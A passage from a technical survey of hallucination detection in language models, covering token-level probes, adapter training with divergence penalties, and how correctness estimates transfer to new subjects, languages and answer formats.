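The average token loss is 1.93, even though the head has found the error. Most of this loss comes from "born" and "in", so training on it would push the head to flag two harmless words. The span loss is 0.11, because the entity is false and the highest score in the span is 0.90. At $\omega = 0.5$, the combined loss is 1.02.

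If the year had been correct, the same scores would give a span loss of 2.30. The loss is low for a correct entity only if every token has a low score, but for a false entity one high score is enough.

Using the span loss from the beginning would be risky. An untrained head's highest score falls on some token by accident, and the span loss trains it only on that token. If the token were "born", training would raise its score. The token loss first trains the head to recognize roughly which tokens carry information, and the span loss then lets it ignore the rest.

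### Results on long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues trained the heads for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, mostly long answers with some short replies to trivia questions. They compared the heads with three untrained signals. Two of these, perplexity and entropy, measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, and an entity's score is the highest value among its tokens.

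Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings. The model writes several continuations, another model groups those that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes. With ten continuations, the score is 0 if they all agree and 2.30 if they all differ. In the long answers, Obeso and colleagues restarted the model just before each entity and sampled ten continuations, so an answer with 60 entities needs 600 extra continuations.

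| AUROC, with recall at 10% false positives in brackets | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **LongFact (long answers)** | | |
| Perplexity | 0.76 (0.36) | 0.71 (0.30) |
| Entropy | 0.74 (0.29) | 0.71 (0.30) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 (0.27) | 0.71 (0.39) |
| Linear head | 0.85 (0.59) | 0.87 (0.65) |
| Linear head with adapters | 0.89 (0.68) | 0.90 (0.72) |
| **TriviaQA (short answers)** | | |
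| Perplexity | 0.90 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.50) |
| Entropy | 0.94 (0.86) | 0.84 (0.55) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.55) |
| Linear head | 0.92 (0.76) | 0.95 (0.86) |
| Linear head with adapters | 0.97 (0.91) | 0.98 (0.95) |

On long answers, both heads beat every untrained signal by a wide margin. This is probably partly because long text can continue in many ways, so the model's uncertainty may be about which fact to mention next, or how to phrase it, even when the fact it states is right. In a trivia answer, the uncertainty is mostly about the fact itself.

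The TriviaQA figures are higher than they would be on ordinary trivia questions. The model answered each question five times, and Obeso and colleagues kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time. This excluded the questions it got right only some of the time, which are harder to classify.

On three other models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, heads with adapters reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact after training on only 2,000 of each model's own long answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, performance was similar across dates, people, organisations and the other common entity types.

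The yes-or-no question that worked well for Kapoor and colleagues worked poorly on long answers. Obeso and colleagues showed the two Llama models single sentences from their own answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Training adapters on this question helped only marginally. They did not tune the prompt and the training together, so a better version may exist, but the result suggests that scoring tokens directly is safer for long text.

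Untrained signals sometimes beat a linear head. In the table, entropy does so on short answers from the 8B model. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), signals from output probabilities beat classifiers on hidden states in all six tested models above 410 million parameters, by 0.157 in AUROC for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B. None of these models has more than seven billion parameters. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the linear head's clearest gains come from long answers and from the 70B model, so entropy is a sensible first choice for a team with a small model and short answers.

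Evidence conflicts on whether replacing the linear head with a small neural network improves detection. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports that networks detect false tokens significantly better than linear heads, but its method also uses a new four-part loss, which may account for some of the gain. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the two differed by at most 0.01 in AUROC for every combination of three models and four datasets. One dataset, which pairs statements such as "The capital of France is Paris" with false versions such as "The capital of France is Berlin", is too easy to reveal a difference, but the other three also showed little difference.

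### From labelled entities to live text

The AUROCs on long answers cover only entities that the labelling model had already located, so they don't count false alarms on the ordinary words between entities. In live use, nobody marks where an entity starts and ends, and a head could give those ordinary words high scores.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire measured this difference on Gemma 3 12B. They used an early version of LongFact++, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. They split the task between two heads. One predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before, and the other reads the whole entity and predicts whether it is false. They found this division critical for catching errors reliably.

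The second head had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, where Gemini had marked the entities. In live use, it relied on the boundaries found by the first head and read the hidden states of a version of Gemma that reinforcement learning had since altered. With the cut-off at 0.7, 85% of the flagged entities were false, and the system caught 56% of all false entities. Prasad and colleagues did not tune the cut-off, so a lower one might have caught more.

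The answers in that experiment contained about 59 entities each. At these rates, an answer with 60 entities, 12 of them false, would get about seven correct flags and one false alarm. Obeso and colleagues' adapter head on the 70B model, set to 10% false positives, would catch about nine of the 12 and wrongly flag about five correct entities. The models and tests differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they give an idea of how many flags a reader would see.

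Obeso and colleagues consider their heads not yet reliable enough to deploy because recall is only about 70% at a 10% false positive rate. Prasad and colleagues also tested their heads on labels made the same way as the training labels, so their figures may count predictions as correct when they repeat labelling mistakes.

A live detector also has to be quick. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a detector that computes a risk score at each step from the model's internal signals. The score crossed its threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. On false entities, the detector had a precision of 71.8% and a recall of 68.4%, counted by token. These rates depend on how the annotators marked the entities and are not comparable with rates for whole entities.

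### Errors without a false name

The basic method flags fabricated entities, so it misses false statements in which every name is real. For example, it would not flag "Marie Curie studied under Albert Einstein" because both people existed, even though Curie never studied under Einstein.

The labelling model sometimes marked a longer phrase, which let the head learn from some false relationships. For example, it labelled "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", in which the senator and the Senate are real but the connection might not be. Such labels make it less clear what counts as an entity. Obeso and colleagues found that long phrases were a minority, and they list false relationships as a main limitation of the method.

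Checking names and numbers can also miss errors of reasoning. In a long derivation, a wrong step may contain no name or date, and later steps can rely on it even if they are valid in themselves. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore treat the judgement on each step as one observation and keep a running score for the reasoning so far.

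In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) score individual tokens in mathematical solutions. Their detector is a separate small language model that reads the finished text, so it can check a model whose hidden states are unavailable. Four other models each marked the faulty passages in every training solution several times. Each token's label is a weighted average of their judgments, with more weight on the models that agreed best with a trusted set of labels. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but not of mistakes all four share.

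On 500 competition problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 63.6 on faulty solutions, up from 9.9 before training. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55.1. But the small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. The 8-billion-parameter detector flagged 1.3% and had an F1 score of 64.6.

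The training loss may explain some of these false alarms, because it gives extra weight to the rare false tokens, as the loss for the Persian medical heads did to false claims. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are false, each false token counts 19 times as much as a correct one. A token with a 5% chance of being wrong should then get a score of 0.5, which is the cut-off for flagging it.

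## Keeping the model's own answers unchanged

Adapters trained to recognize a model's mistakes can also change what the model writes, and may make it worse at its usual tasks. To limit this, developers can freeze the model and train only a head, or use the original weights to write the answer and switch the adapters on only to score it. They can also use one adapted model for both jobs and add a penalty to the training loss for drifting from the original.

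### What each arrangement costs

A head on a frozen model cannot change the answers and adds almost no computation, but it usually misses more errors than a head trained together with adapters. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found this on long answers.

Papers don't always use "frozen" in this strict sense. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* attaches small networks to a model described as frozen, but its loss includes a penalty that keeps a model with LoRA adapters close to the original. If training changed only the small networks, this penalty would always be zero. The description is defensible because adapters leave the original weights untouched, but they still change what the model computes and writes.

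Kapoor and colleagues switch their adapters on only for scoring. This keeps the answers identical to the original model's, but the question and answer must be processed a second time. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate vectors for each token to avoid recomputing them at every step. The original weights produced those vectors, and the adapted matrices would have produced different ones in the lowest adapted layer and every layer above it, so the scorer has to start again from the first token.

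If a question has 100 tokens and its answer has 500, writing the answer takes 500 sequential steps, while scoring it takes a single pass over all 600 tokens at once. Scoring therefore adds little delay but roughly doubles the computation. The score is also available only after the answer is complete. A system could instead run both sets of weights side by side and score each token as it appears, but this would double the computation at every step and require storing two sets of vectors.

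One adapted model can score its own tokens as it writes them, in a single pass. Because the adapters are always on, developers have to test the model's general ability as well as its error detection, usually at several strengths of the penalty. The extra training runs need little compute. A run on Llama 3.1 8B took Obeso and colleagues less than two hours on one H100 GPU, and every run can reuse the same labels, which cost about $0.70 per long answer.

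### Two measures of drift

At each position in a text, the original model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the adapted model gives it a probability $q(v)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each model with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

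$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

Suppose the next word can only be "film" or "movie". The table gives the divergences when one model splits its probability evenly between the two words and the other puts 99.9% on "film".

| Original model | Adapted model | KL, original first | KL, adapted first | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
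| Even split | 99.9% "film" | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% "film" | Even split | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 |

KL(original ‖ adapted) is large when the adapted model almost never uses a word that the original often used. Minimizing it pushes the adapted model to cover everything the original might write. KL(adapted ‖ original) is large when the adapted model often uses a word that the original almost never used. The adapted model can keep this second divergence fairly low by concentrating on one of the original's options.

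Kapoor and colleagues found that neither order of the KL divergence gave the best performance in their training, and that theory did not settle which to prefer. They chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it worked best. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \kappa\,\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}$ is the binary cross-entropy on the graded answers and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers only the tokens of the answer.

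Obeso and colleagues instead split a fixed total weight between detection and preservation:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is their detection loss for tokens and entities, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.01$, detection has 99 times the weight of preservation, and at 0.5 the two weights are equal. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, they tried the KL divergence with the adapted model first, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a text:

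$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

They also tried the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is the negative log-probability of each next token in the training text. This is a less direct way to preserve a model. Suppose the original model is evenly split between "film" and "movie" at some position, and the training text has "film". The loss is lowest when the adapted model gives "film" a probability of 1. Over a very large number of the original model's texts, "movie" would appear just as often and the difference would average out, but over a limited set, the adapted model can memorise the choices it sees. Some of the training answers also came from other models, so this loss probably pulled Llama towards their wording.

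### Better calibration is not preserved ability

In the test by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, the penalty cut the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC by only 1.4 points. The paper labels the penalty "KL" next to these figures, although its appendix specifies the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The experiment didn't test whether the penalty protects the model. In both versions, the original weights wrote the answers and the adapted weights only scored them, so the adapted model could have lost much of its ability to answer questions without affecting either figure. Researchers would need to have the adapted model answer the questions itself to measure that loss.

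A penalty on wording may improve calibration by limiting overfitting, though the ablation does not test this explanation. Over many passes through the training set, the adapters can become overconfident on questions like those in it. A temperature fitted on held-out answers from the same datasets can't correct overconfidence that appears only on MMLU. The penalty would limit the problem by keeping the adapters near their starting point. The small change in AUROC fits this explanation, since errors in the scale of the confidence estimates affect calibration much more than ranking.

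A goal Kapoor and colleagues set for future work is a single model that both answers and estimates without switching weights. They suggest that developers may need to build the estimate into pre-training, or into the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. One obstacle they see is that this training can change the model's answers, while the grades apply only to the answers it gave before. If the model used to answer "1912" and now answers "1911", the old grade no longer applies, and someone has to grade the new answer while the model is still changing.

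### A direct test on Llama 3.1 8B

Obeso and colleagues did let the adapted model write answers, and tested it in three ways. First, they computed the average KL divergence per token between the adapted and original models, using answers that the original model had written to 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of user requests. Second, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare the two models' answers on the same benchmark. A win rate of 50% means the judge had no overall preference. Third, they measured accuracy on MMLU, with the model reasoning before it answered. The AUROC is for detecting fabricated entities in long answers.

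| Llama 3.1 8B | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, linear head | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

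Without a KL penalty, the model's MMLU accuracy fell by 7.5 points (standard error 0.4), and the judge preferred the original model's answers nearly two-thirds of the time. With a penalty at λ = 0.5, accuracy matched the original's to within the standard error. The adapters kept about nine-tenths of their AUROC advantage over the linear head, so most of what they had learned about detecting errors evidently did not depend on changing what the model writes.

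If the original model is evenly split between two words, a KL divergence of 0.105 corresponds to a split of roughly 73 to 27 in the adapted model, and 0.0046 to about 55 to 45. A divergence of 0.0046 per token adds up to 2.3 over 500 tokens, which means that a typical answer from the adapted model is about ten times as probable under that model as under the original. Even with a strong penalty, then, the adapted model will often word its answers differently. Getting exactly the same text requires freezing the model or switching the adapters off.

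A model can also diverge further from the original without performing worse. With the language-modelling penalty, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased divergence slightly, from 0.050 to 0.061, yet MMLU accuracy rose from 67.4% to 72.1%. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty because it limits divergence directly and gives a smooth trade-off as λ changes. The language-modelling penalty was erratic, and a larger λ sometimes increased divergence.

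They tried nine weights for each penalty. The table gives the win rates against the original model, in percent.

| Weight λ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 32.5 | 39.7 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| Language-modelling penalty | 34.4 | 39.0 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 48.7 | 48.2 |

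At λ = 0.01, neither penalty helped, and both win rates were slightly below the 35.9% for adapters with no penalty. The judge preferred the original until the weight on the KL penalty reached about 0.5.

The 52.8% win rate at that weight is not good evidence that the adapters improved the model. Its 90% interval runs from about 51% to 55%, but Obeso and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the judge's verdicts, which leaves out variation between training runs. The last column (λ = 0.9999) suggests that this variation matters. The detection loss has almost no weight there, so the adapted model should be very close to the original and its win rate should be about 50%. It was 46.3%, with an interval entirely below 50%. Gaps of three or four points may therefore be noise, but the 14-point deficit without a penalty is much too large for that.

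Most of Obeso and colleagues' experiments, including the adapter results on long answers in the previous section, used the language-modelling penalty at λ = 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B, those adapters had a win rate of 34.4% and an MMLU accuracy of 67.4%. A team that wanted to use such a detector live should instead train with a stronger KL penalty, which lowers AUROC by about 0.004.

They measured detection on text written by the original model, but in live use the adapted model would check its own text. With a strong KL penalty, the two kinds of text should be very similar, so the AUROC probably carries over. Without a penalty, the adapted model writes noticeably different answers, so an AUROC of 0.894 on the original model's text doesn't measure how well the adapted model would find errors in its own.

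### More cautious answers

Some of the changes in the model's answers were welcome. Obeso and colleagues noticed that lightly penalised adapters sometimes made a model more willing to admit uncertainty, although it was not trained to do so. When asked to solve the anagram "O UGLY NINE", Llama 3.3 70B answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which has different letters. With adapters, it said it could not solve the anagram. When asked for the name of a referee, both versions gave a wrong name, but the adapted model added that it could not confirm it.

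In another example, Llama 3.1 8B listed studies on collagen for knee arthritis with full references. The adapted version also cited studies, but in its reference list it wrote that it could not find them. This is better than a confident false reference, but it would have been better for the reader if the model had not cited the studies at all. On a question about treating mania after childbirth, the adapted 70B model's advice was more cautious about the risks of lithium during breastfeeding, but less detailed.

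These examples are hand-picked, and Obeso and colleagues call the observation anecdotal. They saw the effect only when the head read the model's final layer. Their main experiments place the head at 95% of the model's depth, so the tables above don't include the cautious models. The head's position may explain the difference, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the final hidden state. Training that state to signal a likely error could also make words of doubt more probable. No one has shown that this is the mechanism, or measured whether the cautious models make fewer false statements overall.

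### Separating confidence training from other training

Training a model to state its confidence in words raises the same concern, since models lost accuracy in Cacioli's runs. To tell whether confidence training caused such a loss, researchers need to compare it with similar training that ignores confidence.

Wang and colleagues provide one for Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on mathematics questions by reinforcement learning, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with each of five methods that also reward well-judged confidence. They then repeated the five methods starting from the model that had already completed their supervised stage with balanced confidence targets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions and eight of general questions. The last column shows LiveBenchReasoning, one of the general sets, by itself.

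| Training | Mathematics | General questions | LiveBenchReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 45.4 | 52.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.2 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| Five confidence methods | 63.6 to 65.6 | 43.4 to 44.0 | 25.8 to 33.0 |
| Same five after the supervised stage | 64.8 to 67.6 | 44.6 to 45.7 | 37.8 to 44.6 |

All five confidence methods lowered accuracy on general questions by one or two points, but training with only the reward for correct answers lowered it by about as much. The likely cause is therefore reinforcement learning only on mathematics, not the confidence reward. Nearly all of the loss comes from LiveBenchReasoning, where accuracy fell by about 20 to 27 points with the confidence methods and by 24 points without a confidence reward. On the other seven general sets, the accuracy-only training raised the average from 44.3% to 46.0%. The supervised stage recovered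 part of the loss, and when used by itself it left accuracy on LiveBenchReasoning at 55.8%, slightly above the original model's.

One of the five methods tries to protect the answers differently, by first training the model for accuracy and then optimising only the stated confidence, not the reasoning. In this second stage, average accuracy on the general questions barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.7%, but accuracy on LiveBenchReasoning fell from 29.3% to 25.8%. The drop on this one benchmark may be due to chance. It may also be a side effect of updating weights that the reasoning and the confidence share, which can change the reasoning even when the objective leaves it out.

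## Whether the estimate holds on new subjects, formats and languages

A correctness estimate can be accurate on questions like those in its training data but inaccurate on others. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its accuracy on general reasoning fell. Transfer is an estimator's performance on data unlike its training data. Researchers test it by changing something between training and testing, such as the subject, language, answer format or whole task.

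### New subjects

Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no questions from the social sciences, such as government, economics and sociology. LoRA + Prompt, the design with adapters and a yes-or-no question, still performed about as well on the social sciences as on other subjects. To estimate the mix of subjects, the researchers sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into four broad groups, trained a small classifier on ten questions from each subject to tell the groups apart, and ran it on their training questions. Science, mathematics and the humanities made up a larger share of those questions than of MMLU.

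This is a mild test. Economics was new to the estimator, but the questions were still short exam questions with one accepted answer, and the language model's original training data had included text about economics.

Obeso and colleagues tested their token-scoring heads on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts not used in training. The heads with adapters reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B, no worse than on the general long answers. Untrained signals did worse on the medical prompts. On the 8B model, for example, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.76 on general answers to 0.65 on medical ones. But medicine was not a new subject for the heads, because some of the LongFact++ training prompts covered it. The test therefore shows that the heads work on medical prompts from a different source, but not whether they work on a subject absent from training.

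Shelmanov and colleagues separated the training and test topics more clearly. They trained their uncertainty head only on biographies and tested it on seven other topics, with 100 prompts for each. The table gives the PR-AUC for finding Mistral 7B's false claims. It includes the best of four untrained methods and the best of three other trained methods on each topic.

| Topic | Guessing | Best untrained method | Best other trained method | Uncertainty head |
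|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The head's lead over the best untrained method is 0.16 on biographies and between 0.10 and 0.23 on the other topics, so most of the benefit of training carries over. The head comes first on every topic except landmarks, where Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.01 higher, which is effectively a tie on 100 answers.

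In the table, the head's PR-AUC falls from 0.66 on biographies to 0.34 on landmarks, but this drop doesn't measure how much the head loses by changing topics. Mistral 7B makes far fewer mistakes about landmarks, so even a head that ranked claims equally well on both topics would score lower there. Measuring the loss would require training another head on landmarks and comparing the two.

These topics also may not be very different from one another. All the prompts ask for an encyclopedia-style account of something famous, and the answers consist largely of names, dates and places. Four of the seven prompts ask about people (a film's cast, an invention's inventor, a book's author and an artwork's artist). A head that has learned to spot a false birthplace in a biography doesn't have to learn much more to spot one in a paragraph about a novelist. The results are good evidence for transfer between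 factual descriptions, but weak evidence for transfer to legal advice or meeting summaries.

Shelmanov and colleagues also tried more varied training data, adding to the biographies every other topic except the one being tested. PR-AUC rose by 0.02 on events and by 0.01 on movies and artworks, and did not change on the other four topics. They see this as a sign that more and broader data would help further. They added only about 14,600 claims to the 57,700 from biographies, so a larger effect is possible with more data. But the seven topics would probably also add little if they closely resemble biographies.

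### Other languages

For Gemma 2 9B, Shelmanov and colleagues trained every method on English biographies and tested it on 100 biography prompts each in Russian, Chinese and German. The table gives PR-AUC.

| Method | English | Russian | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Best untrained method | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
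| Factoscope inputs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The uncertainty head beat the best untrained method by 0.09 in Russian, 0.10 in Chinese and 0.13 in German, compared with 0.15 in English. In Russian it only tied with the logistic regression on lookback ratios, a much simpler method.

The clearest failure is in the Chinese results. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the Factoscope method both scored well below the average uncertainty over next tokens, which needs no training. Both use hidden states, while the two methods that held up in Chinese use attention weights. This fits the earlier finding that heads trained on hidden states overfit quickly. But the pattern isn't general, because the two hidden-state methods beat every untrained method in Russian and German.

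GPT-4o labelled the claims in these tests too. If it judges claims less accurately in one language than in another, some of the differences between the columns come from the labels.

### From one answer format to another

An estimator may have to score answers in a different format from those it was trained on. Kapoor and colleagues trained each design on multiple-choice answers and tested it on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice answers was easier. In the other direction, Probe, which reads the last layer of a frozen model, did not transfer well. LoRA + Prompt did, scoring almost as well on open-ended answers as on multiple-choice ones. It even outperformed a Probe trained on open-ended answers.

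One plausible reason that estimators transfer better from open-ended to multiple-choice questions than the reverse is that multiple-choice questions show the alternatives. An estimator trained on them can learn to judge an answer by comparing it with the other options, which it can't do when there are none. An estimator trained on open-ended answers has had to judge each answer alone, and can still do so when the options are visible. Kapoor and colleagues do not test this explanation.

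Obeso and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, in which training on long answers carried over to short ones better than the reverse. They trained linear heads for Llama 3.1 8B on either short replies to trivia questions or long answers, with three random seeds for each amount of data. On short answers, heads trained only on long ones came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. On long answers, heads trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not close the gap.

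Short answers are much cheaper to grade than long ones, so a team would naturally like to train on short answers and apply the result to long ones. In both studies, this worked worse than training on long answers and applying the result to short ones. Obeso and colleagues got their best overall results from a mixture of long and short answers.

Obeso and colleagues used only linear heads in this experiment, so it is an open question whether adapters would fix short-answer training. They expect the gap to remain with adapters because they attribute it to the difference in data, not the size of the head. That is a reasonable guess, but adapters did fix multiple-choice training in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, which gives some reason to doubt it.

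### Tasks unlike the training data

SelfAware is a dataset that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no known answer. If a model gives a definite answer to one of the latter, a good estimator should return a value near 0. Kapoor and colleagues trained on questions with one known answer. On SelfAware, LoRA + Prompt was calibrated on the answerable questions and gave lower confidence to the unanswerable ones than the untrained true-or-false baseline did. That baseline was poor, so beating it is a modest achievement. They plot the distributions of the estimates but do not report how many unanswerable questions still received a high one.

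The estimators were also tested on code, which the training data did not include. Three models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test case. The table compares the untrained true-or-false question with LoRA + Prompt, both rescaled on held-out answers from the original training mixture.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
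|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

The AUROC rose by 19 to 23 points for all three models, but the models produced only 2, 17 and 13 correct solutions. For LLaMA-2 7B, the AUROC of 80% therefore depends on how high two correct programs ranked among the 60 that failed. If one of the two had ranked 30 places lower, the AUROC would have been 55%, slightly below the untrained figure. The two Mistral results are based on more correct solutions and also show a gain, so the improvement in ranking is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

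Calibration improved sharply for Mistral 7B and became three to five points worse for the other two models, a change that could easily be chance on 62 problems. The trained estimators had an ECE of 46% and 56% on those two models, which makes their probabilities useless for code. Only 3% of LLaMA-2 7B's programs worked, so we can work out from its ECE that the average estimate was between 43% and 50%.

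Obeso and colleagues tested a larger shift of the same kind, from fabricated entities to mathematics. Solutions to the competition problems in the MATH dataset usually contain no names or dates to check. The researchers therefore gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens and measured how well this score separated correct solutions from wrong ones. The heads with adapters reached an AUROC of 0.88 on both Llama models.

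This is a surprisingly good result for heads trained to find false names, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that the heads may have learned a broader signal of correctness. Their advantage over other methods was smaller than on long answers, though. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, reached 0.85 on the 8B model, as high as the linear head, and 0.79 on the 70B model. The adapters also helped less than usual. On the 70B model they added only 0.01 to the linear head's AUROC and lowered its recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 0.69 to 0.65.

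Scoring an answer by its highest token score may also contribute. The highest of 800 token scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 200 even if nothing is wrong, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. A detector could get part of its AUROC from length alone, so a fair test would include length as a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues found no consistent relationship between their estimator's confidence and answer length on MMLU, but answers there are short and the estimator gives one value to the whole answer.

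### When the ranking holds and the probabilities fail

On code, the estimator ranks programs in a useful order but gives them the wrong probabilities. A change in how often the model is right is enough to cause this, even if the estimator detects mistakes as well as before.

If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right on the training subject, an estimator that returns only 0.8 or 0.2 could give 0.8 to 400 of the correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. It would be perfectly calibrated on that subject, because 400 of the 500 answers given 0.8 would be correct, as would 100 of the 500 given 0.2. Its AUROC would be 0.80.

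Now the model moves to a harder subject and gets only 200 of 1,000 questions right. The estimator still gives 0.8 to four-fifths of the correct answers (160) and to one-fifth of the wrong ones (also 160), so half of the answers with an estimate of 0.8 are now wrong. The table shows this case and an easier subject on which the model is right 90% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Correct among answers given 0.8 | Correct among answers given 0.2 | ECE | AUROC |
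|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The AUROC stays the same because it compares correct answers with wrong ones and ignores how many there are of each. The probabilities are too high on the harder subject and too low on the easier one. In general, suppose a share $\pi$ of the answers was correct where the estimator was calibrated, and a share $\pi'$ is correct on the new data. If correct answers still get the same spread of scores as before, and wrong answers do too, then an answer with estimate $p$ has a true probability $p'$ of being correct, where

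$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the harder subject, the second fraction is 0.25 / 1, so the odds for an estimate of 0.8 fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

The formula also shows how to correct the estimate: multiply every answer's odds by the same factor. This is the same as adding a constant to the estimator's logit, which Terven and colleagues' two-number correction can do. The only new information needed is the model's accuracy on the new data, which can be roughly estimated by grading a small sample of answers.

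Real changes of subject are rarely this simple. On a harder subject, the model's wrong answers may look more convincing to the estimator, which also lowers the AUROC, and a constant correction cannot fix that. Or the estimator may detect that the subject is hard and lower all its scores, in which case the full correction would overshoot. The results for LLaMA-2 7B's programs look closer to the simple case. The average estimate was 43% to 50%, which would be about right for the same family of models on MMLU, where their accuracy was roughly 35% to 50%. The estimator seems to have kept this level of confidence on a task that the model almost always failed.

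Sarfati and colleagues measured both properties by testing their probe for Eternis-Forecaster 8B on questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera, which differ from the training questions in theme and format. The table compares the probe with the probability that the model writes.

| ECE | Probe | Written probability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions like the training data | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 |
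| Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 |

Sarfati and colleagues emphasise that the probe was better on all three sets. But its error was three times as large on the Al Jazeera questions as on familiar ones, with the gap between confidence and accuracy growing from about 4 points to 14. The written probability also lost most of its ability to rank forecasts on the Al Jazeera questions, where its AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.587.

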